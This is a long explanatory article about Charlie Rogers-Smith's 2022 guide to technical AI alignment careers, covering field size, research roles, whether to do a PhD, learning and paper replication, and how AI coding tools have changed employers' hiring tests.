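# Charlie Rogers-Smith's guide to careers in technical AI alignment

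## What the guide is, what it was compiled from and who reused it

Technical AI alignment is research and engineering aimed at making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Nearly all of these systems are built with machine learning (ML), in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Alignment needs research because developers choose the data and the measure of success but do not write the goals or habits that the finished model ends up with, and cannot simply inspect the model to find them. Some researchers run experiments on existing models (empirical work), while others use conceptual argument or mathematical proof to study systems that may not exist yet (theoretical work). Many entered the field because they think that badly misaligned AI could kill humanity or permanently strip it of control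 over its future, which writers on the subject call an existential risk.

Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* is a long practical guide for people who would like to do alignment research but don't know how to start. It is an example of field-building, which means bringing newcomers into a research field and supporting them there through courses, advice and grants. Rogers-Smith posted it in June 2022 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. The LessWrong copy is dated 4 June, and the text describes which programmes were closed "as of June 2022". An online bibliography wrongly dates the guide 16 August 2023.

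Rogers-Smith's other work is in applied research. Rogers-Smith was third author of Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues' study of European COVID-19 measures, *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (2021), and co-wrote two Palisade Research papers on how further training can undo a language model's safety training. The group's director discussed the Palisade papers in Daniel Filan's podcast episode *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024).

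### The size of the field

The guide's readers were considering a very small field. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, estimated in 2022 that only about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI, a figure it repeats in *AI safety technical research* (2023). A count posted on the EA Forum in 2025 found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, plus about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. These rounded figures come from two tables. The first lists 70 technical organisations with 645 full-time equivalents, 620 of them at organisations still active in 2025. The second lists 45 non-technical organisations with 489 full-time equivalents.

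These figures are rough. The person who compiled them looked for organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. One group, Apart Research, appears twice in the technical table, with 10 people and then with 40. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which is listed with 10, put its technical staff at about 18 and added that many people do safety work in places that never use the label. A member of a Cambridge centre, listed with 25 people in the other table, thought perhaps a quarter of its work belonged there. "AI safety" is also a wider category than alignment, since it includes computer security and forecasting. Still, a rough doubling in three years seems believable. The curve the compiler fitted to the technical staff numbers rises by 21% a year, and working back from 620 at that rate gives roughly 350 people in 2022.

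A fuller count may replace this one. In the spring of 2026, MATS Research, which trains new alignment researchers, paid for a map of every organisation in the field. The contractor who did the counting described the work that June in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), before MATS had released any results. The contractor had similar problems, because some people are listed on the staff pages of several organisations and contractors are not listed on any.

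### What Rogers-Smith set out to do

The guide is for people who accept the case for working on alignment but do not yet work on it. It lists a few introductory readings for anyone who wants the case itself. Rogers-Smith then says straight away that technical alignment may be the wrong choice, which is unusual for a recruiting document. Policy, governance, security, forecasting, grant-making and field-building can also reduce the risk from AI. Impact is "heavy-tailed", meaning that a few people account for most of what gets done, so great work in one of those areas is probably better than mediocre work in alignment.

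According to the table of contents in its Google Doc version, the guide starts with the types of alignment work and how to choose among them, then covers how to pursue each, with a long passage on whether to do a PhD. Next comes what to learn, starting with deep learning, then the rest of ML, and then alignment itself and how to form one's own views about it. Funding is next, followed by general career advice under headings about demonstrating competence, becoming excellent early and getting to know people in the field. Under the final heading, "Take care of yourself", Rogers-Smith mentions having burned out while trying to work on alignment.

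"I'll probably be wrong but I might be helpful," Rogers-Smith writes near the top of the guide, adding that although feedback on the draft was broadly positive, some people may well consider the guide "net-negative", that is, worse than no guide. The worry is that a widely read guide could wrongly push many beginners towards or away from theory, experiments, engineering or a PhD. Rogers-Smith therefore asks readers to treat the text as one input to a decision they make themselves. Beginners may find this difficult, since they turn to a guide because they do not yet have views of their own.

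### A compilation of insiders' opinions

Much of the text comes from other people, as Rogers-Smith acknowledges. The alignment researcher Neel Nanda helped start the project, and Rogers-Smith "straight-up copied stuff" from Nanda and six others: Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave, Dan Hendrycks, Catherine Olsson, Buck Shlegeris and Oliver Zhang. The acknowledgements name fifteen people, including those who commented on drafts, which is a fair number for a field of about 300.

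Rogers-Smith copied most heavily at the beginning of the guide. A one-line note says that the list of roles, which separates people who lead projects from people who carry them out, is "almost all copied" from Rohin Shah's *FAQ* (2021), a page of career advice for alignment researchers. The guide renames Shah's research "helpers" as "contributors" but keeps Shah's first person, so the "I" who claims to know ten people without PhDs who deserved funding to lead research is most likely Shah. Readers who skip the note above the list will attribute that claim to Rogers-Smith. Later parts more often put borrowed passages in quotation marks and name the source, which makes the passages easier to evaluate.

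The guide is about as good a source on what employers look for as a newcomer could get in 2022, because some of the people it draws on worked for those employers. Andy Jones of Anthropic, an AI company, commented on the draft and is also the source of one of its tests for applicants. What staff say they want can still differ from whom their employer hires. The contributors' ties to employers are also a reason for caution about the guide's views on which employers are good.

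The evidence on what makes a newcomer succeed is much weaker. People who got in can describe the route they took, but they have seen far less of those who took the same route and failed. For example, Rogers-Smith observes that people who begin to spend time in alignment communities "seem to start doing much better stuff", perhaps because they find support, pick up unwritten knowledge or hear of openings. It is equally possible that people who are already improving seek out such communities and feel welcome there. Insiders' impressions can't separate the two explanations. That would require following a group of beginners over time, including those who drop out.

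The guide's advice also reflects whom Rogers-Smith asked. The advice on empirical work is detailed and confident, but some version of "I don't really know" appears five times in the part on theory. Rogers-Smith also reports that most researchers think most alignment research other than their own is somewhere between useless and harmful. Collecting more opinions cannot settle that disagreement, and Rogers-Smith does not try to settle it.

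*Advice on pursuing technical AI safety research* was compiled in the same way, from its writer's conversations with alignment researchers. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who also commented on Rogers-Smith's draft, supplied all of its advice on reimplementing published ML methods and edited the rest. Both guides carry much the same disclaimer, that the writer may have got things wrong and that readers should feel free to ignore advice that doesn't fit them.

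### Who reused it

80,000 Hours first recommended the guide and later drew on it for its own career review. Its older review of AI safety research calls the guide its "top recommendation" for readers who already know the problem well. That review dates from 2021, so someone must have added the passage about Rogers-Smith afterwards. The old review divided the work into research and engineering. The 2023 review, which thanks Rogers-Smith for help and names the guide, instead uses the guide's distinctions between leads and contributors and between empirical and theoretical work. It also covers topics that Rogers-Smith had treated briefly or left out, including typical pay, the main research approaches and, in a frank section, the downsides of the career.

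80,000 Hours also reused some of the guide's rules of thumb, and worded at least one differently. In Rogers-Smith's guide, Jones's test is whether a few weeks would be enough for an applicant to add a feature to one of the major ML libraries or repair a serious bug there. In 80,000 Hours' paraphrase, which links to a separate source, the feature is "complex" and the bug "very serious". The difference is small, but it could discourage a reader who is close to the threshold.

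The two texts agree on a good deal, but because of this overlap, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same result from two independent inquiries. 80,000 Hours had Rogers-Smith's help and text, and two of its three reviewers, Gleave and Shah, are people Rogers-Smith had copied from. The agreement does show that the same few people had not changed their minds by 2023.

BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs online courses on AI safety, made the guide a reading in its alignment course. BlueDot's audio version credits Rogers-Smith, "with minor updates by Adam Jones". One update changes the opening paragraph to refer readers who are new to the arguments to BlueDot's own course instead of essays by Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and Ngo. The original guide had already recommended the earlier form of that course, the AGI safety fundamentals programme, as a step in learning about alignment.

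Ngo put the guide on a reading list, *Careers in Alignment* (audio version 2025), which BlueDot also distributes. The list opens with an excerpt from Gleave's career advice, followed by eleven more texts, from which readers should pick the two or three that seem most relevant. The guide is sixth, roughly halfway between the texts for people with little programming experience and those for experienced researchers. Rogers-Smith also recommends at least five of the other ten, so a student who reads both the list and the guide will find many of the same texts in each.

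Ngo's own career advice, published in 2023, has a different purpose. It summarizes what Ngo most often tells people and covers governance as well as alignment. It has much less on courses and application thresholds and more on finding work that suits you, mainly through concrete projects that quickly show whether you are making progress. Ngo is also willing to rank research directions. Rogers-Smith claims no strong view on which alignment work is most valuable, and lists cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (in which a machine learns what a person wants by working alongside them) and John Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions only as examples of theoretical work. Ngo advises newcomers against both, arguing that critics have damaged their core intuitions. A reader of the post objected that the two critiques Ngo cited against natural abstractions had found the core idea promising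 and faulted other things. Opinions like Ngo's give beginners more guidance but can also mislead them. Rogers-Smith's neutrality was the safer choice for a text that would reach so many people, although it leaves beginners to judge which research is most valuable, which is the hardest question and the one they are least equipped to answer.

### How readers received it

Beginners and their advisers liked the guide. In September 2022, *(My suggestions) On Beginner Steps in AI Alignment* (2022) recommended it as comprehensive and noted that many current researchers had given input. Under the forum post, one reader reports having sent it to "lots of people" and asks whether the 80,000 Hours review has now replaced it. Another says it seems to have become the "go to post" for people who want guidance on AI safety careers. This commenter was complaining about the employers that Rogers-Smith calls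 a safe bet and mentioned the guide's popularity to explain why a mistake in it would matter, which makes the remark more credible.

The forum's own record supports this. More than forty posts and comments link to the guide, the latest from June 2026, though some of these are a single post that appeared on both sites. The links show that the guide got attention, but not whether its advice worked for those who took it. The only statement on record about that is a guess. In *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, the contractor who had been counting organisations for MATS came across the guide, called it a "blast from the past", and imagined that those who followed it in 2022 are now among the most impactful people in the world. The contractor had been collecting headcounts and budgets, and the notes don't trace any of the guide's readers, so no data support this guess. Some early readers probably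 did well, but the field roughly doubled in the three years after 2022, which would have helped anyone who entered it that year, whatever they had read.

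## Research, engineering and theory: the roles and the PhD decision

Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* lists six kinds of job, and newcomers who follow the guide first have to decide which to aim for. Most of the jobs are defined by whether the work is empirical or theoretical and whether the person leads research or contributes to it. Employers expect research leads to choose and direct projects, and research contributors mainly to carry out projects that others propose. Leads therefore need more research taste, the ability to judge which research questions are worth pursuing.

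| Role | What the person delivers | Main skills | PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical lead | Projects answered mostly by thinking and writing | Very careful reasoning, excellent research taste, strong knowledge of alignment | Helpful |
| Theoretical contributor | Work on a lead's theoretical project (rare) | Rogers-Smith refers readers to the one known employer | Not stated |
| Empirical lead | Projects that achieve or explain something new with current ML systems | Strong research taste, strong knowledge of alignment and ML, moderate programming | Not strictly required, but most have one |
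| Empirical contributor | Fast, reliable work on a team's experiments | Strong programming and usually strong ML engineering, moderate research taste | Not required |
| Professor | A research programme, plus teaching and supervision of graduate students | Strong research taste, strong knowledge of AI, moderate technical communication | Required |
| Software engineer | Tools and clean code that let others run experiments faster | Strong software engineering, preferably already in place | Not stated |

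In May 2022, Rogers-Smith knew of only one employer of theoretical contributors, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). A year later, 80,000 Hours could name a few more openings, at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but thought most such roles were probably in academia, for example as PhD students on relevant projects. It also reported that ARC would consider people with no research background if they had original ideas, knew a broad range of mathematics and computer science, had some practice in proving theorems or designing algorithms, and had thought a lot about alignment.

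In practice, leading and contributing overlap, because leads have to carry out some of the work and contributors keep having to decide what to try next. In 2022 DeepMind still had separate titles for Research Scientists, who needed a PhD, and Research Engineers, who didn't. Either could lead a project if they persuaded a manager that it was worthwhile, but only scientists were required to lead. OpenAI and Anthropic gave everyone the same title, Member of Technical Staff. Rogers-Smith thought the distinction was disappearing at these two companies, partly because they cared less about PhDs as a signal and partly because their research depended more on large-scale engineering than on new research directions.

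### Choosing by fit

Rogers-Smith advises readers to choose between empirical and theoretical work by personal fit, meaning how good they could become at the work and how much they would enjoy it. This advice is based on the premise that most people in the field think there is good work to do in both areas. If they are right, a beginner can concentrate on becoming excellent at one kind of work and decide later which projects within it matter.

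The premise is plausible but too weak to support the conclusion, because there could be good work on both sides and still far more of it on one. Rogers-Smith writes elsewhere in the guide that even within a single research area, some directions are orders of magnitude more valuable than others. If empirical work as a whole were ten times as valuable as theory, someone with slightly more talent for theory should still run experiments. The best defence of the rule is that beginners can find out within months whether they like writing ML code, but have no good way to tell which side is more valuable, since experienced researchers disagree. Rogers-Smith makes one exception to neutrality, saying that anyone who can become a lead with a good, novel research programme should do so, as Paul Christiano and Chris Olah did.

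Fit is also hard to judge. People often enjoy work only once they are good at it, and some very capable people underrate themselves. Rogers-Smith suggests looking for outside evidence, such as the admission standards of PhD programmes, and asking experienced people for an honest opinion. It is easier for them to give a negative answer if you tell them how useful it would be to hear early that another career would suit you better. The early steps towards leading and contributing are much the same, so a reader drawn to experiments can put off choosing between them. Strong software engineers may not need to retrain, because some engineering jobs on alignment teams require no ML.

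### Trying out theory

Rogers-Smith is least sure about theory, which includes two kinds of work. Mathematical work produces a theorem, a counterexample or a new formal framework. Conceptual work is closer to philosophy. It uses mathematics to check whether a proposed solution works, but its arguments are rarely conclusive. Mark Xu of ARC described most of the job as thinking of good properties for an algorithm to have, then checking whether algorithms have them and searching for ones that do.

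In the suggested test, the reader spends roughly 50 hours reading about one topic and then roughly 50 trying to say something new and interesting about it. One possible topic is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report truthfully what it knows. People trying the mathematical side can summarise existing work if saying something new proves too hard. Rogers-Smith tells readers not to conclude much from a poor result, because the aim is to see whether they enjoy the work and whether it feels productive. That is fair, since a hundred hours is only two or three weeks of full-time work, but it means the exercise tests enjoyment much more than ability. The only proxy for ability is whether the reader could have got into a top PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science by preparing for it as an undergraduate. 80,000 Hours kept the exercise but allows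 between 10 and 100 hours for each half.

Rogers-Smith considers theory much riskier than ML work. Theorists build fewer transferable skills and have less credibility outside the alignment community, and in 2022 they had few organisations to join. They also get little feedback. Without experiments that can plainly fail, they can spend years on a problem and not notice that the answer would not help with alignment. A good mentor could notice, but mentors for conceptual work were particularly scarce. Rogers-Smith guesses that working under a strong conceptual researcher is probably better than a PhD, and that a good PhD is probably better than working alone. A safer route, given in 80,000 Hours' review, is to become an empirical lead first and move into theory afterwards.

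### Whether to do a PhD

The guide argues that someone who wants to lead research should do a PhD by default, unless advanced AI is likely to arrive before the training pays off. Its reasoning is roughly that research leads need research taste, which people acquire mainly by practising research under a great researcher. They most often get that chance in a PhD, and most research leads have done one.

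The weak point is the inference from "most leads have PhDs" to "PhDs produce leads". A graduate student questioned this inference the day after the guide appeared, in *What's the causal effect of a PhD* (2022). The student guessed that a PhD has perhaps a 70% chance of improving research taste if the supervisor has good taste and enough time, but only a 20% chance if nothing is known about the supervisor. Together, these guesses imply that at most two in seven supervisors have both the taste and the time. The student knew of no research that settled the question. They suggested finding people who were undecided about a PhD offer and assigning them at random, but called this plan "slow and daft".

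Some of the correlation comes from hiring rules. If DeepMind requires its Research Scientists to have PhDs, they will have them whether or not a PhD makes someone a better researcher. There are also prominent exceptions. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* points out that the heads of interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. The one at Anthropic is Olah, one of the two people Rogers-Smith presents as model research leads. But a few exceptional people can't show what would be best for a typical applicant. The guide's claim that ten people without PhDs deserved funding to lead research comes with the caveat that several of them might do much better work in five years if they did a PhD first.

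Rogers-Smith wrote that a PhD doesn't look good if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, is five years away, because the student probably won't do any useful work in time. If AGI is 15 years away, the delay matters less. 80,000 Hours replied in its review that the date should hardly affect the decision. It argued that people differ so much in how well they suit a given role that a good fit outweighs a delay, that PhD students can do useful research before they graduate, and that a student who learns that time is short can drop out fairly easily. It may be too optimistic about dropping out. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* was written by someone who dropped out happily, but who had planned before starting to reconsider the PhD later, and who knows students who ought to leave and don't, partly because quitting feels like failure.

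The five-year period that Rogers-Smith worried about ends in mid-2027. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026, its cofounder Benjamin Todd described three possible futures. In the first, AI can do AI research by itself within a couple of years, and AGI follows between about 2028 and 2030. In the second, AI can do this research by itself in the early 2030s. In the third, progress stalls for decades. Someone who starts a five-year PhD in autumn 2027 would finish in 2032, which is too late in the first case and barely in time, if at all, in the second. Todd still thinks most young people should plan for a slower scenario than the fastest one, because a new graduate can do little in the next three years but might be 10 or even 100 times as useful after a decade of experience.

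This is not a conclusive argument for a PhD. Todd's example of a person with a decade of experience was someone who had worked their way up in government. An official's position and contacts could still be valuable once AI does research, whereas research skills may lose value. Research taste might stay valuable for longer than the ability to run experiments, but no one knows how much longer.

Much of the recent disagreement about PhDs is about the alternatives. Adam Gleave, whose earlier advice Rogers-Smith had copied from, argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024) that the alternatives are usually much worse training for research leads. Gleave adds that a PhD is not the best preparation for most roles in the field. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024) addresses people who have finished a training programme such as MATS and have no firm plans.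 It says they should at least apply, because a PhD is often better than independent research and those who applied that autumn would not start for almost a year.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who quit a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany, lists several problems with academic research. Academics have little computing power and cannot look inside the most advanced models. They may not know which safety problems AI companies are facing, and a student may see their supervisor only once a week. Asked in the comments how much computing power matters, the writer called it a "medium-sized deal", since academics can show that an idea works on a small model and leave larger tests to others. The essay accepts the main argument for a PhD, that people develop research taste by being free to have ideas and watch them fail. It also says that PhD students tend to be unhappy. Gleave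 argues that many complaints of this kind apply to any open-ended research. That seems right about slow and discouraging feedback, but not about depending on a single supervisor for years. A commenter made the more practical argument that a PhD is the easiest way for someone without one to get research funding, though the same comment advertised the commenter's own doctoral centre.

Rogers-Smith's rough bar for a decent chance of admission to a top-20 ML PhD programme is a first-author paper at a workshop (a smaller meeting attached to a conference) plus a paper as roughly third author at NeurIPS, ICML or a similar conference. Top-10 programmes expect more. Papers that come out after the application don't count, so undergraduates on a four-year degree have to do much of the research in the summers after their second and third years. Rogers-Smith admits that this takes luck and suggests a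 year or more as a research assistant for those who fall short. 80,000 Hours repeats this admissions bar.

The guide also has a list of questions to help readers decide. Suppose a student called Hannah is finishing a computer science degree and has one first-author workshop paper. A professor outside the top 20 has offered her a PhD place on a grant for making medical image software more reliable, and a small safety nonprofit has offered her a job running experiments alongside a senior researcher. Does she mainly want to do research rather than engineering? She does, so a PhD remains an option. Could she reach the publication bar after 6 to 12 months of full-time research? She probably could. Would she feel a lot better earning more, given that engineers can probably make upwards of $100,000? She wouldn't, really. Would the job give her better mentorship than the PhD? It would, and at this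 point Rogers-Smith's advice is "probably don't do a PhD". The next two answers make the PhD look worse, because its topic has little to do with alignment and she couldn't change it under the grant. She does work well alone and without much structure, as PhD students must, which suggests she would survive the PhD but isn't a reason to choose this one.

So Hannah checks that she will be able to publish, since publications and reference letters largely decide PhD admissions, and then takes the job. Research experience also looks good to employers hiring engineers, while engineering experience helps much less with a PhD application, so Rogers-Smith suggests that undecided people lean towards research. Now suppose that the professor studies interpretability and meets students every week, and that the job consists of maintaining old code. The PhD would then be the better choice, even though Hannah's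 abilities and her beliefs about AI are the same. Her decision depends much more on the two offers than on whether PhDs are good in general.

### What employers wanted in late 2025

Rogers-Smith describes the roles as they were in 2022. MATS offers a later view, based on interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote the report. MATS picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and included only a few people from governance. The report summarises impressions without counts, so it is hard to know how many interviewees supported a given finding. MATS also has a stake in the conclusion that fellowships (fixed-term programmes like its own) are a crucial route into jobs.

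Interviewees described a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money to spend hire mostly people who need little supervision. This makes it harder to follow one of the guide's routes, starting as an engineer and gradually becoming a lead, because it depends on employers willing to train people on the job. If few are, a PhD with an attentive supervisor looks better than it did in 2022, at least for those who can get one.

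MATS also found that the companies building the most advanced models divide safety work in a way that Rogers-Smith's list doesn't. Some people test new safety ideas, and others build the successful ones into products. The second group has to make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. That takes senior software engineers, whom companies mostly find among their own staff. A newcomer who wants to be an "empirical contributor" at such a company therefore has a better chance on the research side.

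MATS sorts people into Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers instead of leads and contributors. The types come from its earlier report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), for which yams, Jones and colleagues drew on 31 interviews. Connectors develop original ideas that link theory to experiments. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from each result. Amplifiers know enough technically to be useful as researchers but are best at managing people and projects or communicating. The 2024 report mentions the lead/contributor split as an earlier framing, but the new types do not simply rename it. Christiano appears as a Connector and Olah as an Iterator, although Rogers-Smith had named both as examples of a lead with a novel research programme. The MATS types describe how people work, while the lead/contributor split describes what their employers expect of them, so an experienced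 Iterator can be a lead. Amplifiers have no counterpart among the guide's six roles, yet in 2024 organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted them more than Iterators.

In late 2025 employers still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily work of running experiments. Organisations also expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. They also said senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors, because juniors often accepted badly designed code that someone later had to rewrite.

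If this is right, the guide's empirical contributor, whose main value is executing other people's projects quickly, has the most to lose. The observation about code is more reliable than the forecast because it describes something these teams had already seen. In 2024, yams and colleagues found that interviewees did not consistently agree about future needs, and that few organisations wanted Connectors. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, its successor's author replied that MATS had not formally checked, but that the types still seemed sound and the emphasis was shifting. The forecast is also not a good reason for beginners to start by inventing research programmes. Inexperienced Connectors tended to contribute little, and one interviewee in 2024 complained of the many "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good.

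### Roles the guide leaves out

A commenter on the guide suggested adding two more kinds of technical work: social science and managing human data. Researchers who try to make AI honest soon have to ask what counts as acceptable evidence, and social scientists have long studied questions like that. Managing human data means hiring and training the people who label examples or judge a model's answers. Both suggestions are reasonable, since alignment experiments often depend on human judgements and someone has to make sure they are good.

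Job advertisements show that information security, the protection of computer systems and data from theft or attack, is a bigger omission. Rogers-Smith mentions security only in a list of other ways to reduce AI risk. An analysis of 3,654 AI safety and security postings on 80,000 Hours' job board, from March 2023 to March 2026, used the board's tags for the main skills each job required. Research was the most common, at 43% of postings, followed by policy at 24% and software engineering at 21%. Information security was at 19%. Of the 645 postings from six AI companies, 49% were tagged with information security and 37% with research. Among all other employers, about 12% of postings were tagged with information security.

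These percentages don't show which jobs are easiest to get, because they leave out the number of applicants. Many jobs never reach the board, and security jobs are included partly because the board covers "AI safety and security", not just alignment. Still, someone with a background in computer security could read the whole guide without learning that AI companies want their skills. The analysis also covered 349 leadership posts, of which 52% asked for management and under 9% for research. That does not contradict Rogers-Smith's claim that leads need research taste, because the analysis identified leadership posts by words in the title such as "Director" or "Head" and would miss a research lead at Anthropic whose title is Member of Technical Staff.

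## Learning the skills, proving them and forming your own views

For people who have chosen empirical work, even provisionally, the learning sequence in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* begins with Python, the usual programming language of ML, and with linear algebra, calculus and probability. Linear algebra deals with the arrays of numbers that make up a model, calculus shows how to adjust those numbers to reduce the model's errors, and probability helps because a model's predictions are mostly odds. People can study the coding and the mathematics at the same time. Rogers-Smith thinks a semester of mathematics classes is enough to start on deep learning, the branch of ML that uses many-layered neural networks, but warns that weak foundations will eventually cause problems.

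For deep learning, Rogers-Smith suggests fast.ai, a practical course that teaches through code more than mathematics, plus a conventional course taught by either Andrew Ng or Yann LeCun. People who already know roughly how neural networks work can skip fast.ai and go straight to the tutorials for PyTorch, a software library for building them. Learners next build models themselves, then study one sub-field in depth, such as language models. They read about ten of its main papers, stopping when they no longer learn much from further papers. They can also gain some breadth by spending an afternoon watching a sub-field's conference talks. Reading about alignment starts with two introductory essays and continues with a seminar, preferably after the deep learning course.

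Rogers-Smith advises learning only enough ML to get into a research environment, which is less than a working researcher knows, because people learn the rest most easily there. That makes sense, since a supervisor can quickly tell a student which papers to skip. But the people who run the research environment decide how much is enough. A professor with a spare project may accept an undergraduate who has finished one course, while a nonprofit with no time to supervise will want much more from a self-taught applicant.

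Ngo's 2023 career advice puts experiments earlier. Ngo thinks people from physics and mathematics often overestimate how much theory they need, because deep learning is a much shallower field. In Ngo's view, first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to begin research, coding skill matters more, and newcomers can pick up many of the ideas of alignment along the way. Rogers-Smith recommends a similar amount of mathematics, a semester, but more study before the first experiment. Ngo's order seems better for someone who can already program, because they can learn from a failed experiment which mathematics they are missing. Someone who can't program has to learn that first under either plan. Anthropic shared this view of coding, at least for strong software engineers, telling them that "ML is the easy bit, we can teach that."

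### Replicating a paper

Paper replication means rebuilding a published method from its description and reproducing its results. Rogers-Smith calls it essential for research contributors and useful for leads. The learner chooses a foundational paper in a sub-field they might want to work in and finds an open-source version of the code for reference. Before spending a couple of hundred hours on the replication, they can send their plan to a lab they would like to join and ask for comments. They then write the model and the training program, test both on a very small problem to catch crude mistakes, and scale up until they can compare their results with the published ones. If the results don't match, as often happens at first, they check one component at a time against the paper and, when stuck, against the open-source code.

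Replication is good practice because the learner knows what result to expect. If a well-established method fails, the fault is almost certainly in the code, whereas a beginner whose new method fails can't tell whether the idea or the code is to blame. Results that are too good are also a warning. A language model learns by predicting the next word, and one common bug gives it that word in advance, so its error falls far below the published figure. Someone testing their own invention might mistake this for a breakthrough. Replication only provides this check if the original result is solid. Rogers-Smith advises against starting with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and notes that papers have described ways in which its common methods don't replicate.

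The easier language-model exercise is to train a small version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, using ready-made code for its architecture. Learners can also try to reproduce "grokking", in which a model that has memorised its training examples is trained for much longer and suddenly starts getting new examples right. The harder exercise is to write the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, from scratch. Learners can then fine-tune a model on human preferences, which is the exercise closest to alignment research. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

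The guide's figures give a rough idea of the time involved. The alignment seminar takes 40 hours (5 hours a week for 8 weeks), and reading the highlights from 20 to 50 issues of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research, takes about 10. With 200 hours of replication, the total is 250 hours, or 25 weeks for someone with a job who can spare 10 hours a week. With 300 hours of replication, it is 35 weeks. Neither total includes the coursework in Python, mathematics and deep learning. Rogers-Smith also thinks that 500 hours of active reading about alignment would help people who enjoy it, which would take another 50 weeks at the same pace.

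### What employers asked for, and what AI has changed

Rogers-Smith quotes three employers on how skilled applicants need to be. DeepMind said it would probably want to interview someone for a research engineering role if they shared its interests and could reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours. A staff member at Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, said that anyone who could implement a transformer in PyTorch should probably already be talking to Redwood. Jones's test for Anthropic is adding a new feature to a major ML library or fixing a serious bug in one.

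Jones's test sounds the most daunting, but it describes someone Anthropic would hire immediately and expect to contribute in the first week, whereas the DeepMind and Redwood tests only indicate when to start a conversation. Rogers-Smith adds that Jones's test doesn't measure whether a person could become that good, so a beginner who fails it learns only that they aren't ready for that job yet.

All three tests date from a time when people wrote most of their own code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that by April 2026 AI was generating 75% of Google's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, subject to engineers' approval. Current models can write a transformer on request, so a working transformer is no longer evidence that the applicant understands one.

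Replicating a whole paper is harder, but AI is catching up there too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts this length at up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and reports that it doubles about every 3.6 months. Replication also has a checkable answer, and the "few hundred hours" in DeepMind's test are for a newcomer rather than an expert. Even if an expert needed 216 hours, models would reach that length after three more doublings, which would take just under eleven months if the trend continues.

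Time limits have also become harder to interpret. METR's pilot experiment *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight working hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older one achieved in eight. The pilot covered only one task, so the exact ratio may not apply to others. Still, an employer who compares two applicants' times without knowing which tools they used could mistake a difference in tools for a difference in skill.

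Anthropic has had this problem with its own hiring. Since early 2024, over 1,000 applicants for performance engineering, which involves making models run efficiently on chips, have taken a take-home test in which they speed up code for a simulated chip. They may use AI, as they would at work. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), by the test's designer, Tristan Hume, reports that by May 2025 more than half of the applicants would have done better by handing the whole task to Anthropic's model Claude. A newer Claude model then beat almost all of them. Hume made the problem harder and cut the time from four hours to two, but Claude Opus 4.5 passed the revised test in under an hour and matched the best human score within two hours.

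Hume decided against banning AI because a ban would be hard to enforce and because people still played a vital role in the team's work with AI, so some test ought to be able to tell them apart. Requiring applicants to beat Claude would not work, since they would spend half the time understanding the problem and the rest trying to keep up with Claude. Hume tried a harder problem from real work, but Claude solved it when given longer to think. Hume then switched to puzzles in a tiny, unusual programming language, which Claude Opus 4.5 could not do well. Early scores matched the quality of applicants' past work, but Hume regrets that the test no longer resembles the job. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the puzzles may no longer work either.

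The rules for other applicants are stricter. Anthropic at first barred AI from applications altogether, as Fortune (2025) reported, and relaxed the ban in July 2025. Under Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), applicants write their own first draft and may then use Claude to refine it. They do take-home tests and live interviews without AI unless Anthropic tells them otherwise. Applicants therefore need to practise with and without AI, because the same employer may watch them code unaided and also expect them to direct an AI model.

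Hume's account of the job suggests what to practise. Performance engineers at Anthropic now spend their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, working out how to verify that those systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides similar evidence from 718 ordinary software companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, code review took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. Checking code therefore became the bottleneck, which may also help explain why MATS heard that senior engineers gain more from these tools than juniors do.

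Replication is therefore more useful as training than as a test. Learners who find bugs by hand, checking their results against published ones, practise what Hume's colleagues now do all day. They would get much less of that practice by asking a model for the finished program, even though it would produce the same graph. It is probably sensible to write the first transformer by hand and use AI on later projects, checking its work closely.

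### Showing other people that you can do it

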